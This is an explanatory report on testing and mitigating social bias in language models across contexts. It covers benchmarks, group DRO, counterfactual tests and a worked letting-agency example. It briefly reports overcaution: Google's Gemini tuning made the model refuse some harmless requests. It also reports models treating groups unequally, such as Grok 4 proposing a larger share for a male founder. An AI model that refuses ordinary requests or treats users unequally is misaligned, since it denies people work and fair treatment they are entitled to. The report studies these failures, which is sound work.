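Karvonen and Marks did not test their edit on medical advice. A small fall in an average test score would not rule out harm there, because only a few questions may depend on a patient's sex.

Google's Gemini chatbot is a public example of bias mitigation applied too widely. In February 2024, it produced pictures of Black, Asian and Native American men when asked for America's Founding Fathers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025). When asked for Nazis, it showed a Black man and an Asian woman in German military uniforms from 1943. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called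 the company "woke".

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google had not intended the model to refuse to depict any particular group.

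The adjustment suited a request for football players but was wrong for historical figures. Google's explanation gives too little detail about the tuning to show whether the main fault lay in the language model, the image model or the instructions passed between them.

### Recognising relevant differences

Most fairness tests would not catch a model that treats groups alike when it should treat them differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as undesirable. They built eight new benchmarks in which half the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear. US law may require the shop to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap.

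The researchers use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness checks whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

A distinction is unwarranted when the question calls for equal treatment. Suppose a developer tells a model to be unbiased and gets these invented results on 2,000 questions.

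| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right group chosen, out of 1,000 questions calling for a distinction | 700 | 400 |
| Unwarranted distinctions, out of 1,000 questions calling for equal treatment | 300 | 100 |
| Difference awareness | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Contextual awareness | 0.70 | 0.80 |

After bias mitigation, the model makes fewer unwarranted distinctions, but it also misses many that it should make. A test containing only questions where distinctions are unwarranted would show only the improvement.

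Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones, where random answers would score about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. They also tried four anti-bias prompts on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. With the prompts, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was.

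Four of the eight benchmarks concern facts and law, while the other four depend on values. In one of the value-based benchmarks, the model must judge whether more effort should go into recruiting members of an underrepresented group into an occupation. People who oppose affirmative action would not consider "no" an error, so a lower score on this benchmark is weaker evidence of harm than a mistake about employment statistics.

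Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Reversing the instruction therefore cannot solve the problem, because the model still needs to recognise which situation it is in. The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and half of them are specific to the United States. The benchmarks also exclude medical reasons for treating groups differently, so they do not test whether an anti-bias prompt would harm the patients in the earlier example.

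### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can train a model to perform well for every group instead of adding mitigation once the model is finished. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. If most of the examples come from one group, the model can have a low average loss and still do badly for everyone else.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Write θ for the model's weights and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g. The objective is

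minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Suppose 90% of the training examples come from group a and 10% from group b, and the developer can choose between two models.

| | Loss for group a | Loss for group b | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, and group DRO selects model 2. Model 2's average loss will be at most 0.30 in any new context that contains only these two groups, whatever their proportions, as long as each group's people and correct answers stay the same. This is useful if, for example, the developer treats each hospital's applicants as a group and expects later customers to have different mixtures of the same applicants.

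The guarantee does not cover a third group. If the training data contain no Portuguese nursing résumés, the maximum cannot include a loss for them. Model 2 could have a loss of 2.0 on those résumés without any effect on its training objective. Training on several groups may still improve the model's performance on a new one, but the objective does not ensure this. The developer also has to define the groups, so a difference nobody thought of may remain hidden within one of them.

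Even for known groups, good results in training may not carry over to new people. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large networks could bring every group's training loss close to zero and still do poorly on new examples from some groups. Combining group DRO with a penalty on large weights, or with stopping training early, raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Higher accuracy for the worst group does not ensure demographic parity or equalized odds, so a developer would still need to check those separately.

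### Training on gender and testing on other attributes

Some mitigation carries over to attributes missing from its training examples. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five methods psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model has to recognise a stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong and replace it with a fairer judgement. For "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", the replacement might be that leadership depends on skill, experience and judgement. In another, the model has to imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype.

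The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender, then tested it on other attributes. All five methods reduced bias beyond gender, by up to 14.8%. The paper's abstract and results describe this as a percentage reduction, but its introduction calls it a reduction of 14.8 percentage points. A bias score of 20 would fall to about 17 in the first case and to 5.2 in the second.

The 14.8 figure is also the largest improvement, not the average, and comes from one fairly small model. The attributes were absent from the fine-tuning examples but presumably appeared in the model's pretraining data. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model now processes social information differently or has learned to give answers that score well on such tests. Another language model generated the fine-tuning examples, which may have made them less varied than real prejudice.

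These results fit some evidence that teaching a model principles works better than training it on specific cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on ethical advice reduced misbehaviour in quite different situations, while training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not results on separate audits. But Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Neither measured fairness across deployment contexts.

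### Bias in generated code

A language model can write a program that contains a bias as an explicit rule, such as adding a point to an applicant's score if the applicant is male. An employer may then run the program thousands of times without using the model again.

Many models write out their reasoning before they write a program. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDebias, a method that checks this reasoning for bias. It adds a sentence stating that the reasoning is biased, then measures how easily the model predicts that sentence. If the sentence is easy to predict, the method treats the reasoning as biased and has another model rewrite it. The first model then writes the program using the revised reasoning.

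The researchers developed the detector on tasks about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. They also tested it, without further training, on 32 tasks from another benchmark. These tasks covered areas such as housing and public benefits, and attributes such as religion and marital status. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the only model they tested on the new tasks.

| Tasks | Biased programs before | Biased programs after |
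|---|---|---|
| Hiring, admission and treatment | 58% | 9% |
| 32 tasks from another benchmark | 60.0% | 54.4% |

The method removed about 84% of the measured bias on familiar kinds of task but only 9% on new ones. The 9% figure comes from 320 programs, of which about 174 were biased after mitigation instead of 192. If the programs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Sun and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The share of programs that used the relevant attributes and avoided the sensitive ones rose slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%, so the method did not reduce bias just by deleting useful rules.

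On the original tasks, the bias measure checks for rules that mention a sensitive attribute directly. It can miss a program that marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, even if this in effect excludes one ethnic group. A method that removes explicit rules could therefore score well while leaving less obvious discrimination in place.

Researchers disagree about whether asking a model to reason reduces bias. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the average share of biased programs across their nine models from 64% to 40%, although one model became slightly worse. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that prompting models to reason step by step amplified stereotypes across 343 tasks. The studies used different tasks, so developers should test the effect on their own task before relying on either result.

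### Reducing one gap and widening another

Mitigation can also fail when it reduces the measured gap but leaves or creates differences that the measure does not capture. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences. The data included 660 pairs of messages for men and women and 1,980 comparisons between age groups. The topic and the position on climate change were the same within each pair.

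One measure, the Persuasion Bias Index, adds up scores for language that expresses agency, certainty and commands. Islam edited the messages to make the totals within each pair more alike. Two language models not used in the editing, Gemma and Olmo, then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3 where higher numbers mean a larger difference.

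| Comparison | Gap in the index before | Gap in the index after | Change in Gemma's rating | Change in Olmo's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.727 | 0.309 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| Age | 0.744 | 0.298 | +0.041 | +0.053 |

These edits followed fixed rules about words. When a language model rewrote the gender pairs to bring their index scores together, the ratings rose further, by 0.090 and 0.103.

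Part of the explanation may be that the index leaves out warmth. Adding several qualities into one total can also hide differences. In an invented example, one message scores 0.6 for agency and 0.1 for certainty, and another scores 0.1 and 0.2. Their totals differ by 0.4, and their separate scores differ by 0.3 on average. If an editor raises the second message's certainty to 0.6, the totals become equal, but the average difference between the separate scores grows to 0.5.

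The increases Islam reports are statistically significant but small, and they concern only messages about climate change. The language models' ratings also may not reflect what people would notice. Only one person rated a set of 160 pairs for comparison, and the correlations with the models' ratings were only 0.21 to 0.35.

Islam had more success when a separate model judged the four qualities directly and accepted only edits that reduced the differences. The best version that edited one message per pair lowered Gemma's average rating by 0.022 for gender and 0.026 for age. Olmo's ratings supported this version's advantage over a simpler editing rule in three of four comparisons. Some accepted edits still changed the content, including one that changed both the age group the message addressed and an important recommendation.

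## How can an evaluation include contexts the model was not trained or tuned on?

Developers can mistake a narrow mitigation for a general one if they test it only in the contexts they built it for. Sun and colleagues' method for correcting biased reasoning removed most of the measured bias on familiar programming tasks but very little on new ones. Evaluators can check for this problem by withholding some contexts from development, varying the context systematically, changing details that should make no difference, or having a language model write new scenarios.

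Because a model's pretraining text may already contain something similar, these tests mostly concern contexts that are unseen in fine-tuning, mitigation and prompt writing.

### Withholding whole contexts

Leave-one-context-out evaluation has five steps:

1. Divide the available data by context, such as occupation, region, year or social group.
2. Set one context aside. Do not use its data to fine-tune the model, build the mitigation, write the prompt or choose the passing score.
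3. Develop the system on the remaining contexts.
4. Measure the fairness gap in the withheld context.
5. Start again from the original model with a different context withheld, until each has had a turn.

This invented table shows the demographic parity gap of a résumé screener in four occupations, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Gap if the developer uses its data | Gap if the developer withholds its data |
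|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 2 | 3 |
| Sales | 2 | 4 |
| Driving | 3 | 5 |
| Nursing | 3 | 14 |

The average gap rises from 2.5 points to 6.5, but most of the increase comes from nursing. The mitigation might work by raising women's scores, which helps in three fields where managers had preferred men but hurts in nursing, where they had preferred women. The developer should therefore report each context separately.

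If the developer instead shuffles all the résumés and tests on a random fifth, about four-fifths of the nursing résumés will be in the development data, and the measured gap will be close to 2.5 points. A random split estimates how the screener will treat more applicants from the same mix of occupations, but not how it will treat applicants in an occupation the developer had no data on.

A large gap in a withheld context may have a cause other than the missing data, however. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing distribution shift, gives the example of counting wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, so the heads there are harder to count even for a model trained on local photographs. The paper recommends testing two models on the same withheld data, one developed without any data from that context and one developed with some. The middle column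 of the invented table provides this comparison. Without it, the developer could not tell whether the 14-point gap came from the missing data or from some difficulty particular to nursing.

### The CivilComments task

In CivilComments, one of the WILDS datasets, a model has to decide whether readers' comments on online articles are toxic. Labels record which of eight identities each comment mentions, if any: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or white. WILDS calculates accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity, and reports the lowest of the 16 figures as the worst-group accuracy.

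DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model, classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in the worst group. Training it with group DRO, which focuses on the worst-off group, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

The test comments come from articles that are absent from the training data, but all eight identities appear in training. The 56.0% therefore shows how badly a model can treat a group that appears in its training data, but doesn't measure how it treats one that doesn't, such as Dalits.

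In another WILDS task, the model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review, and none of the reviewers in the test data appear in training. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%. The disparity was similar among reviewers who did appear in training, so absence from training does not explain the low accuracy for some reviewers.

Sometimes a performance gap appears only when two things change together. WILDS includes a task on classifying land use from satellite images, in which a model was trained on images from before 2013. Its accuracy differed between world regions only on images from later years. An evaluation that withheld regions but not years would have missed these differences.

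CivilComments remains difficult. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that ordinary training had the highest average accuracy but failed on the worst group. A method that extends group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 49.4 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. A model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people and flagged the rest as toxic.

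Newer general-purpose models still have this problem. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) combines the predictions of eight of them, the largest with 24 billion weights, and learns how much to rely on each. Its best version reached 72.1% accuracy overall and 59.7% in the worst group. This gap is much smaller than DistilBERT's, but mainly because overall accuracy is lower.

### Withholding groups from the mitigation

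An evaluator can also withhold some social groups from training. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) randomly divided 47 identity words into 35 for training a mitigation and 12 for testing it. If the bias shrinks for the 35 words but not for the 12, the mitigation works only on the words used to train it.

*Open-DeBias* (2025) tests models on whole categories of bias withheld from training. In one experiment, the researchers trained small sets of added weights on 300 examples from each of five categories (age, gender, geography, size and weather), then tested the model on the remaining examples and on 26 other categories, including cultural, racial and appearance biases. The method did better than the unmodified models on a broad range of the new categories. Because all 31 categories belong to the same benchmark, the experiment is weaker evidence about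 how the method would perform on a new kind of task.

The main limit of withholding a context is that the developer must already have data from it. A collection with no Portuguese nursing résumés, for example, cannot be used to test how a system treats them. A withheld context can also easily become part of development if the developer sees a poor result, adjusts the mitigation and tests again. WILDS reduces this problem by keeping three separate sets of contexts, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.

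### Crossing contexts in a grid

A tester who has no data from a context can describe it in the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, did this with StereoSet, a 2021 benchmark in which a model chooses between a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. They left the options unchanged and added a premise that varied in four ways:

- the location, one of 12 countries in the G7 and BRICS groups;
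- the year, one of five from 1990 to 2030;
- the style, which was gossip, ordinary talk or a direct statement;
- the observer, described as similar or dissimilar to the person in the premise.

Combining all the options gives 12 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 360 contexts for each item. The full test ran six models on 50 items in every context, or 18,000 prompts per model at each of three temperature settings. A smaller test ran eight models on all 4,229 items, with 72 contexts and two baseline prompts per item, or about 313,000 prompts per model. The paper reports 13 models, but its lists for these two tests name 12, two of which were in both.

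To measure how much one dimension matters, Basu and Chakraborty calculate how often the model picks the stereotype at each level of that dimension. They take the standard deviation across levels for each item, then average over the items:

dispersion = (1/number of items) × Σ SD of the item's stereotype rates across levels

Suppose a model picks the stereotype for one item 80% of the time with a similar observer and 60% with a dissimilar one, and does the reverse for another item. Its average rate is 70% with both observers, so comparing averages would show no effect, but the dispersion is 10 percentage points. In a milder real example, Claude Haiku 4.5's average rates with the two observers differed by 0.1 points, but its dispersion was 3.1 points. Some of that dispersion may come from the order of the answer options, which varied between prompts.

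The next table gives the main contrasts from the full grid at temperature 0, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Overall stereotype rate | Gossip minus direct | Dissimilar minus similar observer | 1990 minus 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.5% | 4.0* | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.9% | 4.1* | 0.1 | 5.1* |
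| DeepSeek v3.2 | 70.3% | 3.1* | 13.3* | 6.4* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 72.3% | 7.0* | 3.0 | 9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | 77.7% | 1.0 | 11.7* | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 4.8* | 3.2* | 4.9* |

DeepSeek and Grok picked stereotypes far more often when the observer was dissimilar, while Claude's average hardly changed. A company choosing between these models would want to know which dimensions will vary in its own product.

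According to the paper's abstract, the 1990 context significantly raised stereotype selection in every model tested on that contrast. In the full grid, it did so in only four of six models. In the reduced version, it did so in all eight, by 1.5 to 8.0 points. The gossip context had a less consistent effect. In the reduced version, it lowered stereotype selection in the smaller Llama model and in Mistral, by up to 2.6 points.

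Adding context did not always make models pick stereotypes more often. For three open-weight models, the average rate across the contexts was 2.2 to 7.9 points lower than with the original StereoSet prompts, so testing with only the original prompts would have overestimated it.

The wording of the question makes all these figures hard to interpret. It asks which option "most people would consider typical", so a model could pick the stereotype because many people hold it. The results for 1990 are especially doubtful, since picking more stereotypes for that year may accurately reflect what people thought then. Basu and Chakraborty accept that they may be measuring knowledge of stereotypes, and argue that the instability of this knowledge still matters to applications that depend on such judgements.

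Their hiring example, which asks which of three candidates most hiring managers would prefer in a given place and year, has the same ambiguity. GPT-3.5 chose the graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, in 20% of answers about 2024 and 2% about 1985. The lower figure could reflect prejudice in the model or a fair guess about hiring managers in 1985. A test of discrimination would have to ask the model whom to hire.

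An English prompt that mentions India tests how a model responds to the country's name, which may differ from how it responds to someone in India writing in Hindi. When the researchers translated 2,000 items into Hindi and Chinese, stereotype rates changed little, and no difference from English was significant.

A grid also misses any dimension its designer leaves out. Contextual StereoSet, for instance, always uses the same task. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) varied the task and found that it could change the result of an audit. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text, and counted outputs containing stereotyped keywords. In story continuations, the rate exceeded 5% for all four groups. In memos from a personnel department, it exceeded 5% for none. An auditor with a 5% limit would have flagged every group or none,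 depending on the kind of text tested.

### Changing only what should not matter

An invariance test uses counterfactual pairs to check that an irrelevant cue has no effect. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) states the requirement strictly: if two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute, the output must be the same. For systems that give a score, the 2018 paper on text classification measures the average change:

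gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the counterfactuals x′

Here f(x) is the score for the original text. Suppose a toxicity detector gives "My neighbour is Muslim" a score of 0.30. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" lowers the score to 0.10, and replacing it with "Jewish" lowers it to 0.20. The changes are 0.20 and 0.10, so the gap is their average, 0.15.

Someone has to decide beforehand which cues should not matter, and this depends on the task. One practical way is to write down what a fair answer should depend on, then sort the cues into those that must not change the answer, those that should, and those on which reasonable people disagree. Pregnancy, for example, must not change a promotion decision but should change a calculation of leave.

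Even a simple swap of identity words can change the right answer. The 2018 paper gives the example of a comment that is toxic because it attacks a vulnerable group. If a tester substitutes another group's name, the comment may no longer be toxic, in which case the detector's score should change too. Swaps are easier to interpret in comments that are harmless to begin with.

Asking people can help when it is unclear whether a system should treat two texts alike. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) collected such judgements for a toxicity detector. It warns against using them directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications, because the participants were mostly in the United States and were neither directly affected nor experts in discrimination law. A tester working in another country or on another task would need new judgements from people who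 know that setting.

Swapping identity terms can also make a sentence sound odd. Rauh and colleagues point out that writers often specify a minority identity but leave a majority one unstated. People write "the gay man" more readily than "the straight man", so a model may respond to the unusual phrase as well as to the identity.

Language models are sensitive to wording in general, and a tester who changes only a demographic detail can mistake this sensitivity for bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender changed the answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions, while merely paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

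The remedy is to paraphrase each text without changing any identity, and use the result as a baseline. The direction of the changes also matters. If swapping names changes 15 decisions in 100, eight in favour of men and seven in favour of women, the model is erratic but not clearly biased. If 14 of the 15 favour men, it is biased. The same paper used this approach and found clear gender bias in identifying people's occupations from biographies, so the baseline does not hide every real effect.

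Fixed templates cause similar problems. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that small edits that kept a template's meaning changed the measured bias on four tasks, sometimes reversing its direction. Templates can also exaggerate how clearly models' internal values separate texts about different groups. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), replacing template sentences with natural paraphrases cut this separation roughly in half, although the groups were still easy to tell apart.

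Rewording a prompt may change how often a model refuses, even if its bias score stays the same. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated places on qualities such as how smart the residents are. GPT-6 Luna's bias score stayed near zero when the researchers reworded the template. But when they identified places by coordinates and reversed the rating scale, the model refused 61% of the questions about intelligence, up from 10%. This was the largest effect, and a tester who discarded refusals would have missed it.

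A system that ignores a patient's sex when it matters would pass an invariance test, so the tester also needs some pairs for which the answer should change. The result for a pair can depend on the surrounding text, as Kumar and colleagues showed by adding one irrelevant sentence, so the tester should present the pairs in several contexts.

### Letting a model write the scenarios

Withholding data, building a grid and swapping cues all start from contexts someone has already thought of, but a language model can generate thousands more. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CAB by searching for realistic questions that produce biased answers.

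In their system, a generator model writes a question with a gap for the user's sex, race or religion. A target model answers it three times for each way of filling the gap. A judge model compares the answers and scores them for bias, for how relevant the attribute is to the question, and for how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, each from 1 to 5. It also scores refusal from 0 to 1. The scores combine as follows:

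fitness = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

With bias at 4, relevance at 2, acknowledgement at 1 and no refusal, the fitness is 4 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 3.2. If the difference arose because the model refused to answer one group, the fitness would be 1.6. The system then writes more questions on topics that scored well and also tries new ones.

The search covered nearly 25,000 questions and used six fairly small target models. The researchers removed unsuitable questions by hand, most often because they repeated another question, and kept 407. In one, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the founder when he was male and an equal split when she was female.

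Staab and colleagues then tested nine leading models of 2025, none of which had been a target in the search. Average bias scores on the questions about sex ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 means no bias. More than 65% of those questions drew a biased answer from at least one model, a share that is high partly because nine models answered each question.

When names replaced the explicit labels, average fitness fell by about 40%. By contrast, research on dialect found that indirect cues produced more negative judgements than naming a race did. A tester should therefore include both explicit and indirect cues.

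The scores can help developers compare models or find topics that need attention, but they do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter bias, because the researchers kept questions that had already produced it. To estimate that rate, a developer would also need to keep a random sample of all the valid questions, including those that produced no bias.

### What the generator leaves out

A generator tends to write about what was common in its training text. The CAB questions concern three attributes in a Western, English-speaking setting. More questions from the same generator might not reveal a problem with caste.

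Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, took their topics from an outside list, the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They paired each of 268 activities from the survey with race, gender identity and political ideology, for 804 pairings. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for each pairing with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It also wrote 20 personas for each social group and made the choice as each persona. The researchers kept scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

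Two researchers then read each scenario without knowing which attribute it tested, to check whether the wording gave it away. If both guessed correctly, they reviewed the scenario together. They excluded 26 of the 40 scenarios they reviewed. One excluded scenario involved a choice between exploring international foods and browsing local products, which could link race with being foreign.

The final collection has 506 cases. In one case, 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while all the personas in every other political group did. In nearly half the cases, every persona in at least one group made the same choice.

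Some of the cases may be due to chance, since the system could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it found no difference. Even if there were no real differences, four attempts at each of 804 pairings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce about 150 cases. To see whether the differences recurred, the researchers ran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices followed the same order in 92.8% of cases on Gemini and 94.1% on Qwen.

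This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation for most cases, but it does not separate the three models' biases from the generator's. All three used personas whose backgrounds and preferences GPT-5.4 had written. If it had written conservative personas who disliked computers, any model would have had them fill in the census on paper. A better test would use scenarios and personas written by people or by an unrelated model.

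Human reviewers can also miss bias. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair deserved a review for bias. Participants who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary persona insisted on making its own name tag. Ratings from a general crowd cannot replace ratings from people in the groups concerned.

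### Choosing an independent judge

Open-ended answers usually need a judge, and a judge that took part in the mitigation is a poor choice. If a developer keeps only the drafts that one model scores as fair, that model will later score the system well, even if the drafts merely avoid the phrases it flags. In Islam's study, climate messages improved on the index that guided the editing but not in the ratings of two outside models.

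A judge should also be independent of the generator, or the two may have the same gaps. In CAB, GPT-5-mini did both jobs. Staab and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet rejudge the answers about sex and found small differences with no consistent direction. However, Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the nine models tested, so its own answers were among those it judged. The original judge's scores also correlated well with those of 47 people.

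A program can record some outcomes without a judge, such as whether a chatbot offers someone an appointment, how many documents it asks for and whether it refuses to answer. An evaluator should use these outcomes where possible and use a judge only for qualities such as tone.

### Testing a tenant-enquiry assistant

Suppose a letting agency builds an assistant that answers messages from people looking for a home. It says whether a property is available, asks for documents and offers viewings. The agency has messages from Leeds, Cardiff, Glasgow and Belfast, and plans to sell the assistant to agencies elsewhere. This example and its results are invented.

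Before testing, the agency writes rules on which details about an enquirer should affect the assistant's response. An enquirer's name, dialect or religion must not affect whether the assistant offers a viewing. A wheelchair user who asks for step-free access should be shown different properties from other enquirers, but have an equal chance of a viewing. Tenants' groups and a housing lawyer review the rules.

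The agency sets aside all the Belfast messages and the latest three months of messages from the other cities, and nobody uses them to write the prompt or adjust the mitigation. During development, the agency also withholds the messages from Leeds, Cardiff and Glasgow, one city at a time. Belfast is a useful final test because names there can suggest whether someone is Catholic or Protestant, which the developers may not have considered.

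The final test covers every combination of the four cities, three property types, short and long messages, and two situations (an ordinary day and a day when, according to the prompt, only a few viewings remain), which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 contexts. In each context, the agency tries 50 enquiries in four versions, pairing each of two names with each of two wordings that mean the same thing, for a total of 9,600 conversations. The difference in results between the two wordings is the baseline for judging the difference between the two names.

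A model from another company generates 500 further enquiries based on complaints and situations that tenants' groups describe. The sender might be a daughter writing for a mother who speaks little English, or a man leaving a hostel. People from several communities remove implausible enquiries without seeing how the assistant answered. The agency tests all the remaining enquiries, whether or not they seem likely to cause trouble.

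The agency saves every prompt and answer, the model version, the temperature, the filters in use and the number of attempts. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard report, the Fairness Card, that includes such details along with each group's refusal rate and the scoring method. The agency counts a refusal as no viewing. It rates the tone of the answers with a judge model that was not used for the mitigation or to write the scenarios, and people check a sample with the names hidden.

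The grid might give these results for names that suggest a Catholic or a Protestant enquirer.

| | Catholic name, viewing offered | Protestant name, viewing offered | Decisions that change with the name | Decisions that change with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Cardiff and Glasgow | 80% | 81% | 6% | 6% |
| Belfast, ordinary day | 78% | 80% | 7% | 6% |
| Belfast, few viewings left | 41% | 52% | 15% | 7% |

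In the first two rows, changing the name matters about as much as rewording the message. When viewings are scarce in Belfast, it matters twice as much, and 13 of every 15 changes favour the Protestant name. The agency would have missed this if it had tested only the cities it used in development, or tested Belfast only on an ordinary day.

The agency should correct the problem before offering the assistant in Belfast. But once it has used the Belfast results to do so, Belfast is no longer a withheld context, and the agency needs messages from another city for its next final test.

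## How far can results from tested contexts be extended to untested ones?

Suppose an agent in Bristol buys the letting agency's assistant, which the agency tested only in Leeds, Cardiff, Glasgow and Belfast. Results from those four cities are evidence about Bristol only if something links Bristol to them. The agency could assume any of three links:

- Random sampling: the agency picked the tested contexts by chance from a larger collection that includes Bristol.
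- Bounded difference: Bristol differs from a tested city by no more than a known amount.
- Shared mechanism: whatever makes the assistant fair or unfair in the tested cities also operates in Bristol.

The agency cannot rely on random sampling here, because it used the cities it had messages from. Bounding the difference between contexts is also hard. Under the bounded-shift theorems, a limit on how much the applicants change implies a limit on how much the gap can grow, but finding the limit on applicants usually takes data from the new context. If the agency had messages from Bristol, it could test there instead.

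A shared mechanism is a more plausible basis for extending results to untested contexts. If a model learned in pretraining to associate names with social groups, it may respond to those names in any city. But a shared mechanism is a better guide to where bias will be worst than to how large it will be. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini a user's name either through ChatGPT's Memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats, or through a profile that the user writes. Across 66 tasks, the rates of harmful gender stereotypes with the two methods correlated at 0.94, but were about twice as high with Memory. A tester who tried only the profile could have predicted which tasks would be worst with Memory, but would have underestimated the rates by about half.

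### 300 contexts without a failure

Random sampling supports a more exact claim. Suppose the agency has a list of thousands of letting agencies, picks 300 at random, tests the assistant with each one's messages and finds no unfair treatment. Let p be the share of agencies on the list where the assistant fails. The chance that one random pick is not a failure is 1 − p, so the chance that all 300 are clean is

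(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p were 1%, the probability of finding no failures in 300 contexts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a clean result would be unlikely if the failure rate were 1% or more. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.994%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, 3 divided by the number of contexts is a good approximation of this upper limit.

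The calculation assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they detect only half, the bound doubles to about 2%.

The bound also covers only what is on the list, so it does not apply to a private landlord who was never included or a use that somebody invents next year.

Even on the list, the remaining 1% can contain most of the harm. Suppose the assistant treats people unfairly at every agency that mainly serves refugees, and these make up 0.5% of the list. A random sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time, and the bound would still be correct. One failing agency might also handle a fifth of the country's enquiries. The tester could allow for this by picking agencies in proportion to their enquiries, but this would make small agencies less likely to be picked.

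### More contexts or more prompts

A tester who can afford 10,000 prompts might run 1,000 in each of 10 contexts, or 100 in each of 100. The better choice depends on how much results vary between contexts and between prompts. Write σ_c for the standard deviation between contexts, σ_p for the standard deviation between prompts within a context, m for the number of contexts and n for the number of prompts in each. If the tester picks contexts and prompts at random, the standard error of the overall average, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

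√(σ_c²/m + σ_p²/(m × n))

For a yes-or-no result that comes out each way about half the time, σ_p is 0.5. Let σ_c be 0.10.

| Contexts | Prompts in each | σ_c²/m | σ_p²/(m × n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
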